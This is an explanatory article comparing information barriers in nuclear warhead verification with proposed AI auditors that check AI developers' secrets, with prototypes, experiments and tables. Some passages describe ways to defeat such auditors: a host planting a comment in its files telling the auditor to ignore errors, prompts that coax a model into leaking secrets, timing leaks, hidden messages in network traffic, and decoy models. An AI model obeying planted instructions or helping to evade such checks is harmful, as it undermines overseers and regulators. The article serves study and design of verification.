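# Information barriers and unattended monitoring in nuclear verification as models for AI auditors

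## Checking a secret without seeing it

An information barrier is a combination of hardware, software and procedures that lets a machine measure a secret object and release only an agreed, non-secret result. Governments and weapons laboratories have worked on such barriers for decades, mainly so that one country could check another's nuclear warheads without learning how to build them. Nuclear inspectors also rely on unattended monitoring, in which instruments keep recording at a site while no inspector is there. Researchers who study international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn on this experience, and some propose that an AI model could examine an AI developer's secrets.

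In the usual nuclear example, two countries have agreed to dismantle some of their warheads. One brings out a sealed container that it says holds a warhead of a type the agreement covers, and the other sends inspectors to check. The inspectors may not look inside, because the design of a warhead is among a state's closest secrets. Even a full record of the radiation coming through the container wall could reveal part of it. Unrestricted access would make the check fairly simple technically, but Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, expect no foreseeable treaty to allow it.

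When inspectors come from a country without nuclear weapons, the host has a legal reason, as well as a national security one, to hide a weapon's design. Under Article I of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, the recognised nuclear powers may not help a state without nuclear weapons to make them. Article II forbids those states to seek or accept such help. A careless inspection could therefore put both sides in breach. Between two nuclear powers these articles matter less, and the main reason for secrecy is to keep the design from an adversary.

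In arms control, the host is the party that owns the container, and the inspector is the party that needs convincing (many papers say "monitoring party" or "verifier"). The inspector is a state or an international body, regardless of whom it sends. The host's statement of what the container holds is the declaration. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) reduce most treaty monitoring to two requirements: the host makes a declaration about an item, and the inspector verifies it without observing any sensitive information. They add that nearly all the difficulty comes from the condition that the inspector observe no sensitive information.

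Measuring nuclear material inside a closed container is routine when nothing about it is secret. Inspectors already measure nuclear waste and spent reactor fuel this way, using the gamma rays and neutrons the material emits, and both sides can read the same instrument. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the nuclear explosives in a warhead, emit radiation that a detector can pick up from a few metres away. In an intact warhead, though, other materials surround them, absorb some of the radiation and distort the rest. Mayhew and colleagues point out that this is a problem for both parties. The distortion may let a dishonest host pass off some other radioactive material as a warhead, and it may also reveal the internal layout of a real warhead to a skilled analyst.

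So the detector goes behind a barrier. Its electronics compare the reading with criteria that the parties agreed beforehand, such as a minimum mass of plutonium or a match with a reference warhead, and a display outside shows the result, which can be as little as yes or no. A practical barrier has several layers, so that a single broken part or programming error does not reveal the reading. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that a barrier good enough to protect the host also hides from the inspector almost everything that could confirm the declaration.

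Even a perfect information barrier can only check whether a container holds what the host says it holds. It cannot detect warheads that the host never declared. Nuclear inspectors learned from experience that checking declared items and finding undeclared ones are separate jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, had in practice concentrated on declared material at declared sites until the discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapons programme in 1991. When South Africa gave up its own weapons, the agency needed "any time, anywhere" access to satisfy itself that the country had declared everything.

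A measurement also loses its value unless someone can show that the container on the dismantling bench is the one that passed the test. Both the warhead and the measuring device need a chain of custody, which is an unbroken record showing that nobody has swapped or altered them, kept with seals, cameras and witnesses.

### Two kinds of trust in one machine

Authentication gives the inspector confidence that the equipment's results are true, while certification gives the host confidence that the equipment releases no secrets and is safe to use on site.

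The host has to consider unintended leaks. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, a talk from Sandia National Laboratories, lists radio emissions, stray signals on cables and sound. He also gives a subtler example. The machine finishes counting sooner when the source is stronger, so the inspector can learn something about the source just by timing the count. The inspector, in turn, worries about what Tolk calls a hidden switch, a feature that lets the host alter the answer in real use even though the machine performs correctly in every test. Performance testing will not find such a switch, so the inspector has to examine the hardware and read the software, preferably somewhere the host cannot interfere.

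These two kinds of work conflict. Suppose the inspector examines the device on Tuesday and finds it sound, and the host then takes it away overnight for its own checks. By Wednesday the inspector can place little trust in Tuesday's findings, because the host could have added a switch overnight. If the host checks first, it has the same doubt, because the inspector could have added a transmitter. MacArthur and colleagues observe that each party will insist on the last private inspection, and only one can have it. The problem gets worse after the first real measurement, because the machine may then hold traces of the secret, which gives the host good reason never to let the inspector take it apart.

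The host has an advantage over the inspector. The device stands in the host's building, and on Tolk's list of certification procedures, only trusted personnel may be alone with it once the host has certified it. MacArthur and colleagues concede that the host demands total confidence while the inspector settles for "appropriate" confidence. They see two checks on the host. The inspector can veto a design it does not trust, and in most treaties the roles swap, so a host who abuses the position will soon be the inspector in the other country. The veto is a real check, but swapping roles works only between equals. A country without warheads never becomes the host, and a company does not inspect its regulator. MacArthur and colleagues also set aside the case inspectors worry about most, in which one party has no commitment to the agreement.

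The two sides disagree much more about access than about design. Both want a machine that is simple, modular and fully documented, and both want to forbid the other to install any "black box", a part they do not fully understand. MacArthur and colleagues therefore have the two parties jointly build several identical copies of the device, so that the inspector can choose one at random to use and take another home to pull apart.

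Authentication and certification mean something different outside arms control. In everyday computing, authentication means checking at login that a user is who they claim to be. In business, certification usually means an outside body's statement that a product or firm meets a standard, while information-security specialists use the word for a comprehensive assessment of a system's security controls. In arms control, the host certifies an information barrier for its own protection, so an inspector can't tell from a device's certification whether to trust its readings.

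### The AI counterpart

An AI developer asked to prove that it follows a rule is in the host's position. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a rule under which developers must test future leading models for how much they would increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and must reduce any unmanageable risk before large-scale release. To check compliance, an inspector would want the model, the data and the code, all of which the developer guards. The most valuable item is usually the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. In this respect the AI host has more to lose than the nuclear host, because a spy who copies the weights has the model, while a spy who learns a warhead's design still needs plutonium and a factory to build the weapon.

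Baker and colleagues call the two parties the prover and the verifier, terms from computer security. The prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier a government body or a third party. Baker and colleagues also keep the nuclear distinction between declared and undeclared activity. Verifying that a developer's declared models, data and code have the required properties is a separate task from making sure that no data centre is running anything undeclared.

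Some proposals would give the first task to an AI auditor, an AI model that examines the host's private data, code or models and reports an agreed verdict to the inspector. The term "AI auditing" more often means people auditing AI companies, as in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers third-party assessment of the companies' safety and security practices.

Designs for AI auditors rely on a few existing technologies. An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, copy and test, so the host and the inspector could each test the same auditor separately before giving it access to a secret. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file changes and does not reveal the contents. An inspector can compare hashes to confirm that the model under examination is the one the host declared earlier, much as an unbroken seal shows that a container has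 not been opened. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that can prove which program it runs and keeps that program's data hidden, even from the computer's owner.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines hashes with a trusted execution environment to check a developer's account of how it trained a model. A program checks one block of the training run at a time. It loads the model's recorded state into protected memory and compares the hashes with those on file. Then it recomputes the training steps and accepts them only if the results match the developer's records within a small numerical tolerance. It outputs "pass" or "fail". This is effectively an information barrier, though no AI model makes the judgment.

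Such a scheme still leaves the question of who last had private access to the equipment, but part of that question now concerns the chip factory. If one side does not trust the firm that made the processor, the processor's proof of which program it runs is no more trustworthy than a seal supplied by the host. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by monitoring the link between a data centre's computers and the outside world instead of the individual chips.

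| | Nuclear case | AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Design of the warhead | Model weights, training data, code |
| Declaration | "This container holds a warhead of the agreed type" | "We ran the required tests on this model before release" |
| Instrument | Radiation detector behind an information barrier | AI auditor on protected hardware |
| Result | Agreed yes or no | Agreed verdict, such as "complies" or "does not comply" |
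| Host | State that owns the warhead | Developer or state that holds the model |
| Inspector | Another state or the IAEA | Another state, a regulator or a third party |

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed the nuclear record and was fairly hopeful about verifying AI treaties. In both fields, the rules would bind companies as well as governments, the secrets are valuable, and potential cheaters have ample resources. The strongest verification system of each kind (against the spread of weapons, for limits on arsenals, and for test bans) has had no known major failure. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no greater than those nuclear negotiators had managed. But the nuclear systems tracked missiles, declared nuclear material, and the shock waves of test explosions.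 None had to confirm the identity of a secret object through a barrier, so their record is weak evidence that a machine can do this reliably.

### Treaty practice up to December 2026

No treaty has yet used an information barrier to check warhead dismantlement, and no AI treaty has used an AI auditor.

The nuclear gap exists partly because earlier treaties aimed to make a surprise first strike impossible, so they limited the missiles, submarines and bombers that could deliver one and used counting rules for the warheads. Mayhew and colleagues describe the systems for confirming a warhead's identity as somewhat mature, but add that none has been used in a treaty. The closest attempt was the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed an information-barrier system for weapons-grade material but only identified possible approaches for plutonium.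 The initiative lost political momentum before they had settled how to authenticate the equipment.

A future treaty might well need the machine. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) says that an agreement on all types of warheads would probably require intrusive verification. The need also grows as arsenals shrink, because hiding a tenth of its weapons gains a state far more when the other side has 100 left than when it has 4,000.

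No such treaty is in prospect. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired on 5 February 2026. On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement laid out no steps towards limits on arsenals, as the Arms Control Association reported in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Its editorial of the same month, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), adds that Washington has no negotiations under way with Moscow or Beijing.

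Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. The two governments have set up something more modest. Their summit in Washington in September 2026 produced a channel for dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). By 12 November they were developing a direct alert line for serious incidents and planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November by a group of Chinese and Western researchers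 (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), reports that the available verification methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research and testing.

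## How proposed AI auditors work

Baker and colleagues describe three options for carrying out the test once a host's secret data is inside a protected machine: fixed code, a human auditor and an AI auditor. They differ in how well the tester can adapt to what it finds and how much information it can carry away afterwards.

Fixed code runs a test that both sides wrote out in full beforehand. It can add up the computation in a training run, or ask a model a set of questions and score the answers. Each side can read the code line by line before agreeing to it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried something similar, running confidential safety evaluations on protected processors with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. But the programmers must foresee every form the evidence could take. A program that looks for a banned file by its name misses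 a renamed copy. Requiring hosts to supply records in a set format helps, but it can't cover everything.

A human auditor who finds an odd entry in a log can ask for the file behind it and design a new test on the spot, but then leaves knowing what was in the file. Baker and colleagues treat this leak as a matter of degree. The parties could let the auditor see everything the auditor asks for, or only a final yes or no, which leaves little to investigate with. They could also agree on a fixed amount of information, for example enough to learn which parts of a declaration deserve a closer look. A harsher option is to have volunteers do the work in physical isolation.

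An AI auditor can also change course as it works, and its operators can wipe its memory when it finishes. In 2025, Baker and colleagues could not tell when AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) would be capable and reliable enough for the job, so they worked out their detailed protocols for fixed code. Researchers have since built working auditors and can now count the auditors' mistakes.

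Wiping the auditor's memory removes what it has kept, but an inspector could still word a test so that the answer gives away a secret. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the answers very short and letting tests run the host's model without reading its weights. The host could also insist on seeing the tests in advance, although it could then prepare for them.

### A model in place of a trusted third party

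Two people who want to know which of them is richer, without revealing their wealth to each other, can each tell the amount to a friend they both trust, who then names the richer one. Cryptographers have studied this "millionaires' problem" since 1982, when Andrew Yao showed how to solve it without the friend. Cryptographic methods suit small, exactly specified calculations, but become impractical for loosely defined questions about large amounts of text or code.

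*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as the trusted third party, in an arrangement called a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, and limits on inputs and outputs. In the millionaires' problem, where two people want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth, the inputs might be two whole numbers and the only permitted outputs "first" and "second".

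In one proposed audit, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores private user data insecurely, and the business does not want to show its code. The two agree on a model and a prompt and fix both in the system. The model can read the code and the database but cannot change anything, and it can output only "yes" or "no". The system alerts both sides if the answer is "yes", meaning it found a violation. It sends nothing otherwise, so the regulator can't tell a clean result from a system that never ran. Later designs avoid this by signing every verdict.

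The arrangement works only under three conditions. The model must keep no memory between uses. The path that information takes through the system must be fixed in advance, in a way both sides can verify. And the model must be able to do the task and behave as both sides expect. As an example, Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip with an open-weight model built into its circuits. The parties X-ray the chip and compare the image with the blueprints. They put it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, cut the power to erase its memory, and let it answer only with a number from one to ten. Apart from the model, this design closely resembles the information barriers that weapons laboratories build.

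The guarantee is weaker, though, than that of a cryptographic protocol, which comes with a proof that it gives the right answer and leaks nothing else. An AI auditor's answer depends on the model's judgement, and Shumailov and colleagues accept that nobody can fully prove it correct, partly because a question in ordinary language has no exact mathematical form.

In their own test, they took a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points, gave each point one of three colours, and asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash whether any two linked points shared a colour. The model was right 35 per cent of the time. When it approved a colouring it was correct 83 per cent of the time, but it approved only 14 per cent of the valid ones. It did better at writing a program to do the check, which suggests that an auditor should write code for exact questions and use its own judgement only for vague ones. The model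 dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a version built on commercial hardware, an Intel server processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics chip running in their protected modes. Duddu and He ran three modest-sized open-weight models on three tasks: answering questions about a private document, comparing several parties' private lists, and searching a private database.

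Protected hardware alone did not keep the data secret. It stops outsiders from reading the machine's memory, but a cleverly worded question can still get a model to put the secret in its answer. Duddu and He trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to check each answer for sensitive details and rewrite it if necessary. With both defences in place, they measured negligible leakage, and the models' scores on general tests fell by less than six percentage points. However, the same model, Qwen3-8B, both filtered the answers and judged whether any paraphrased secrets had slipped through, so it would probably have missed the same paraphrases both times. An auditor that can only answer yes or no needs much less of this protection.

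Duddu and He also had to prevent the kind of leak that Tolk described for radiation counters. A language model takes longer to write a longer answer, so an observer who timed the answer could learn, for instance, roughly how much two secret lists have in common. To prevent this, Duddu and He make the model pad every answer to the same length.

To show that the right model did the work, the processor signs hashes of the model, the input, the prompt and the output. The signature includes a random number chosen by the inspector, which proves that the signature is not a copy of an old one. The inspector can then confirm which model gave which answer on which data, without seeing the data. The scheme requires both sides to trust Intel and Nvidia.

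### A plan that both sides sign

In another 2026 design, both sides sign a plan that sets out their agreement as a list of every input, step and output. Each step is either ordinary code or a prompt for a named open-weight model. A trusted execution environment carries out the plan, and neither side can change it without the other's signature.

Suppose a rule forbids training on a certain collection of laboratory protocols for growing dangerous viruses, and an inspector wants to know whether a host's new model was trained on it. The two sides must first agree on what "used in training" means. They have to decide whether a stray copy of one page, a translation, or a summary written by another model counts, and whether the rule covers data that the host used only for testing. One side drafts the plan, the other edits it, and both try out the wording on harmless sample data. Each can do this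 on its own computers because the auditor model is open-weight.

When both have signed, the audit could run like this:

1. The host starts the program in the trusted execution environment. The processor signs a statement of which program it has loaded, and each side checks that this is the program they agreed.
2. Each side encrypts its data so that only the protected program can read it. The inspector sends the forbidden collection, which it may not want to share either, and the host sends its training files.
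3. Code computes hashes of the host's files and compares them with the hashes in the host's declaration. If they differ, the run stops with an error.
4. Code searches the files for passages that match the collection exactly or closely.
5. The model reads the doubtful passages and decides, following the agreed prompt, whether each one comes from the collection.
6. Code counts the confirmed passages, compares the total with the agreed threshold, and releases a signed "yes" or "no". It discards everything else.

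The last step protects the host even if the model misbehaves. Fixed code controls what leaves the machine, so a run can release only a yes, a no or the error in step 3. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and the possible error raises the maximum to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A host that thinks a "yes" is wrong can appeal inside the same machine.

The training data for a leading model can run to trillions of words, so the model in step 5 will probably read only what the search in step 4 passes on. The search might miss protocols that the host had thoroughly reworded. Duddu and He avoid this problem in their database task by having the model read every record in a fixed order, after which the processor signs proof that the model skipped none, though their database held only 1,000 passages.

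A "no" also applies only to the files that the host supplied. If the host left the forbidden collection out of both its declaration and the files, every step would pass. The inspector therefore needs separate evidence that the model came from the declared files, such as the block-by-block recomputation of training in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. Connecting the machine directly to the host's data centre would leave less room for selective disclosure but expose many more of the host's secrets to the machine.

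Combining human and AI auditors is one way to narrow the gap. A human expert spends time inside the company, works out which questions matter, and turns one of them into a plan that runs regularly and releases perhaps one bit a week. The expert returns occasionally to check that the plan still draws on the company's real systems.

### True-or-false questions and a signed transcript

A single yes or no gives an inspector little information about a broad question. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), by Rowstron of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes a system of three AI agents that lets the inspector ask a series of narrow questions instead. The inspector's agent breaks the broad question into true-or-false questions and chooses each one based on the previous answer. The auditor runs inside a trusted execution environment and looks for the answer in files it requests from the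 host's agent.

The host first signs a ticket that limits the inspector to, say, 40 questions and the auditor to 50 requests per question. It then starts the auditor and gives it the ticket, followed by a signed list of the hashes of all the host's files. The auditor can list the files, search them or read one. It checks each file it reads against the signed list and stops if the hashes differ, so the host can't change a file during the inspection. The auditor can reply to the inspector only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and gives no reasons.

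The host and the auditor each keep a running hash of their exchange. Each new hash, Hᵢ, covers the previous hash together with the latest request and reply:

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, requestᵢ, replyᵢ)

Altering any line of the log would change every hash after it. After each answer, the host signs the current hash and the verdict, and the auditor signs a short certificate for the inspector. At the end, both sides receive the full log, including the auditor's reasoning, but only the host can decrypt it.

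The auditor's log is the main defence against a host that plants instructions to the auditor in its own files, such as a comment telling it to ignore errors. The comment might work, but the log would show that the auditor had read it. The inspector can use that evidence only if a court or a treaty body makes the host open the log.

The limit on questions protects the host. Each reply is one of four options and so carries at most two bits, which means 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. One session is therefore too short to extract a 256-bit encryption key, but four would be enough, so the limit must cover all of an inspector's sessions together. Forty questions may also be too few for some audits. In Rowstron's main experiment, checking five properties of one body of code took between 23 and 54 questions, so the longest audit could have revealed up to 108 bits.

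For that experiment Rowstron chose 21 published computer-science papers whose code was public, and treated the code as secret. The auditor had the code, and the inspector's agent had the paper and five questions. An audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. Rowstron then repeated the whole exercise, giving the inspector's agent a different paper picked at random from the 21.

| Question about the code | Verdicts with the right paper | Verdicts with a wrong paper | Codebases whose verdict changed |
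|---|---|---|---|
| Does it implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no | 20 |
| Is there good evidence that it produced the paper's results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | 19 |
| Does it seem complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 |
| Is its cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 |

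The system did well on the first two questions. It rejected every mismatched paper, although a random swap is easy to spot. With the right papers it gave five answers other than "yes", and Rowstron inspected these and found that they seemed correct. One concerned the Sarathi-Serve project, whose paper apparently pointed to a different version of the code from the one under audit. The verdict was right about the files but may have been unfair to the researchers, a risk for any host that supplies the wrong folder. In a harder case, an early draft of Rowstron's own paper described limits on questions before they had been added to the code, and the auditor reported them missing.

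The last three questions do not depend on the paper, so their answers should have stayed the same, but more than a quarter of them (18 of 63) changed. On cryptography, five verdicts switched between "yes" and "no". Rowstron counts the changes as less than 20 per cent of all answers and says that they mostly involved borderline cases, which is plausible. But an inspector who received only one run's verdict could not tell that it was borderline.

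Rowstron did not check every verdict by hand, so there is no overall accuracy figure. As a control, he asked Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, to answer the same questions with full access to the code. It disputed 11 of the 105 verdicts, all on the last three questions. In two cases it found no sign of the flawed custom cryptography that the verdict described. The inspector's agent had written the explanations for those verdicts after seeing only true-or-false answers, which may be why it got details wrong. The control was not independent, because the tool had access to the original verdicts and used the same Gemini model as the auditor.

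The test also left out much of the secrecy. Rowstron's computer had no trusted execution environment, so he simulated one. The auditor sent its requests to Gemini over the internet, which let Google see parts of the host's files. A small open-weight model inside the protected machine would avoid this but would probably judge less well. Rowstron checked the protocol with formal verification software, which confirmed that the record-keeping resists forgery and that the files stay hidden from the inspector. The proofs do not cover whether the auditor's answers are right.

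### Hashing the traffic and checking a sample

All these designs rely on the host to hand over the right data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* instead proposes a network tap on every line between a group of AI chips and the outside world. The tap reads all the traffic and computes hashes of it, which commit the host to a record of what passed. Later, the inspector can pick any hash and require the host to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The host does not know in advance which records the inspector will choose, and can't alter one without changing its hash.

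A dishonest operator might still hide messages in the timing of the signals or in little-used parts of the network traffic, so the design includes a gateway device to remove them. It also uses passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light and contain no electronics, to give each side its own copy of the signal. Each side processes its copy on its own computers, so the two sides don't need to agree on a chip that both trust.

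A fuller version of this architecture, still a working draft in 2026, puts the checking in a sealed room on the host's site. When a chatbot sends a reply, for example, the tap releases a hash of the traffic that contains it, and the host records what the traffic was. When the inspector later asks for that record, the host sends the prompt, the reply and the model's weights into the room. Each side has its own computers there, which rerun the model on the prompt and check that it produces the same reply. The inspector's AI agents then read the exchange and judge whether it broke the rules, for example by explaining how to build a weapon. Only a signed verdict leaves the room, over a line that both sides can watch.

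The inspector might make thousands of such requests a day, since a modest random sample can expose violations even when they are rare. The inspector can also recheck old records with better software, so a host that cheats today could be caught later.

Rerunning the model works only if it reproduces the result exactly. Small differences in the order of the arithmetic can change a model's output, so the host must log technical details such as how many requests the chips were handling together. Training is harder to check than chatbot replies because the chips constantly exchange data among themselves, out of reach of a tap on the outside lines. To check whether the host had used the forbidden virus protocols, the inspector would have to rerun a stretch of training from a saved copy of the model. Baker and colleagues warn that taps able to read all the traffic between chips would require changes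 to the cutting-edge hardware that carries it.

Another proposal is for two rivals to share a secure computing site. The inspector supplies and runs the computers, so it can be confident in the results. The host controls the space around them, blocks radio signals, supervises the operators and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. Each side thus physically controls what it worries about most, and neither has to trust the other's equipment.

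### What exists so far

Of the four designs, three have at least a prototype.

| Design | What exists | Data in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Capable Model Environment | Duddu and He's proof of concept on protected Intel and Nvidia hardware | Public collections of text and questions |
| Signed plan | An open-source prototype that runs in a real trusted execution environment but is not ready for regular use | Example plans |
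| Agentic Witnessing | Rowstron's prototype, with a simulated trusted execution environment and a remote model | Public code |
| Network taps and sealed room | Designs only; a demonstration tap device would take a small team of engineers a few months, by its designers' estimate | None |

None of these prototypes has examined real secrets held by a host with a reason to cheat. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys work on running AI agents in protected hardware. It finds several components mature enough for limited use, but no established framework that joins them into a secure system. A trusted execution environment can attest only to what runs inside it, while an agent constantly relies on files, tools and other agents outside it. Rowstron's auditor, for instance, depends on the host's software to find and deliver the files. The signed list of hashes reveals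 whether the host altered a listed file after signing, but not whether it left a file off the list.

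## Agreeing what the machine reports and what follows an alarm

Every proposed AI auditor reports a very short verdict. Before the first run, the host and the inspector have to agree on what that verdict means and what they will do if it is bad. Weapons laboratories spent decades learning to turn a secret measurement into a verdict, and they built instruments that worked, but they made much less progress in deciding what should happen after a bad verdict.

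### Thresholds and reference items

A machine behind a barrier can reach a pass or fail result in two ways. It can compare its measurement with a threshold that both sides know, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Specialists call a property tested this way an attribute. The machine can instead compare its measurement with a template, which is a stored measurement of a reference item.

Attributes are the easier of the two to check, because anyone can test the machine with ordinary plutonium of known mass. But the parties have to write the threshold into an agreement, so it can't be secret, and a threshold that reveals nothing sensitive tends to be loose. *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000) describes the early thinking as a naive hope that some set of harmless measurements would separate warheads from everything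 else. Warhead designs vary so much that a range wide enough for all of them also admits objects that are not warheads. For instance, the United States has made public that every plutonium pit (the core of a warhead) in its arsenal holds at least 500 grams, according to *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* (Yan and Glaser). A 500-gram threshold would therefore reveal nothing new, but half a kilogram of plutonium scrap would pass.

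Templates can be much stricter because each type of warhead has its own, the exact values stay behind the barrier, and the parties negotiate only the method of comparison. The machine can compare the dimensions of internal parts, which no host would agree to write into a treaty. Kane and colleagues consider templates harder to fool, as do Yan and Glaser.

American laboratories had template systems working by the 1990s. Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed one called CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) in 1988 and later tried it on warheads and their components. Between 1999 and 2001, Sandia National Laboratories built the Trusted Radiation Identification System, or TRIS, which uses a cruder detector. TRIS sorts the gamma rays from an item into 16 energy ranges and compares the totals with those in the template. That was enough to identify various types of weapons and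 components in tests at Pantex, the warhead assembly plant in Texas. Pantex had used an earlier version since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium pits in their containers, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020).

A match proves only that two objects produce similar detector readings. If the host supplies a decoy as the reference, every copy of the decoy will pass and a real warhead will fail. Specialists call this the initialisation problem, and some call the required authentic reference the "golden warhead".

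One solution is for the inspector to pick a warhead at random from those deployed on missiles. To defeat this, the host would have to put decoys on its missiles in advance, which would weaken its own forces. The method works only for warhead types still in service, and the inspector must keep an unbroken chain of custody from the missile base to the dismantling plant. Kane and colleagues also suggest measuring many supposedly identical warheads at a depot and deriving the template from the whole group, which fails if most of the group are decoys. The parties could also run an attribute test on the reference to rule out the crudest fakes. They must then store the template so that neither side can open or alter it alone, although some later designs compare items without storing a secret.

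A hash comparison is a very strict template, and its reliability depends on who supplies the reference. The initialisation problem arises when the host supplies the hash of the model it claims to run. The host can declare a harmless model from the start, use a different one for its real work, and still match its own declaration every time. The audit for forbidden virus protocols avoids this problem because the inspector brings the forbidden collection. For a declared model, the nearest equivalent of picking a warhead off a missile would be to take the reference from the service that paying customers use, since a developer that put a decoy there would lose its customers.

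### The Trilateral Initiative

The most thorough attempt to agree on attributes was the Trilateral Initiative of the United States, Russia and the IAEA. Russia proposed it, and Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, launched it in September 1996. It aimed to place surplus plutonium from both countries' weapons programmes under permanent IAEA monitoring so that neither could return it to weapons. The shape, mass or composition of much of this plutonium was still secret.

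The three parties first had to decide how much the inspector should learn. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) lists four options. The IAEA could accept only plutonium that its owner had already processed to remove every secret. It could accept plutonium in secret forms without asking whether it came from warheads. It could confirm that an item was a warhead or part of one. Or it could follow warheads from the moment the military took them off their missiles. The parties chose the second option because processing everything first would have been slow and costly, and the last two carried too great a risk of leaks. The instrument therefore did not need to be able to identify warheads.

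It had to answer three questions about plutonium instead:

1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1?
3. Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed threshold?

Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 are isotopes, forms of the same element whose atoms differ in weight. Weapon designers want plutonium-239. Plutonium-240 builds up as fuel stays in a reactor, so a low ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 indicates weapons-grade material. The parties left the mass threshold to be set separately for each storage facility.

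The instrument, called AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays), needed two kinds of detector. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so a high-resolution gamma-ray detector can confirm that plutonium is present and measure the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Finding the mass also takes a neutron multiplicity counter. Atoms of plutonium-240 sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons at once, and the counter estimates the amount of plutonium-240 from how many neutrons arrive together. The computer then divides that amount by the ratio to get the mass of plutonium-239. If the counter finds 210 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio is 0.07, the item holds 210 ÷ 0.07 = 3,000 grams of plutonium-239. That is above a 2-kilogram threshold, so the light for mass turns green.

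Calibration was harder than usual because the stock was secret, so inspectors could not learn to trust the instrument by testing it on samples from that stock, as they normally would. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) explain in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* that the parties had to choose methods they could calibrate with unclassified sources, even sources quite unlike the secret items. The machine also has two modes. In open mode, it measures an unclassified source and shows the inspector all the data. In secure mode, it shows only the lights, and a separate "watchdog" circuit cuts the power and empties the memory if anyone breaks in. The detectors and computers receive no signal about which mode is on, so an inspector who has watched the machine work in open mode has some reason to trust it in secure mode.

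The Initiative ended in 2002 without an agreement. Cliff and colleagues give several reasons. The United States wanted both countries to submit similar amounts of plutonium in similar forms, but it planned to submit whole pits, while Russia planned to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls. Russia's governor at the IAEA could not get Moscow's permission to negotiate. A separate American-Russian deal on disposing of plutonium, signed in 2000, drew political attention away, and new governments in both countries had other priorities. Some practical matters were also unresolved. Mayhew, in *Verification Is Possible*, mentions disputes over what would count as an irreversible commitment and an unofficial estimate of $10 million a year to run the scheme.

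Work on the instrument continued without the IAEA. *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019) reports that the United States paid for the final version and the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built it. In June 2009, VNIIEF demonstrated it to an American delegation at Sarov over three days.

The Americans sat in a conference room outside the secure area. Each morning a camera filmed the measurements, and each afternoon the Americans watched the recording with Russian experts present to answer questions. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes how the Americans checked that the film was genuine. Each day they handed over an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. They telephoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. At one point they chose which plutonium source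 the operators would measure next.

VNIIEF had made four certified plutonium sources for the tests, plus an "imitator" that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The machine's mass threshold was 2 kilograms.

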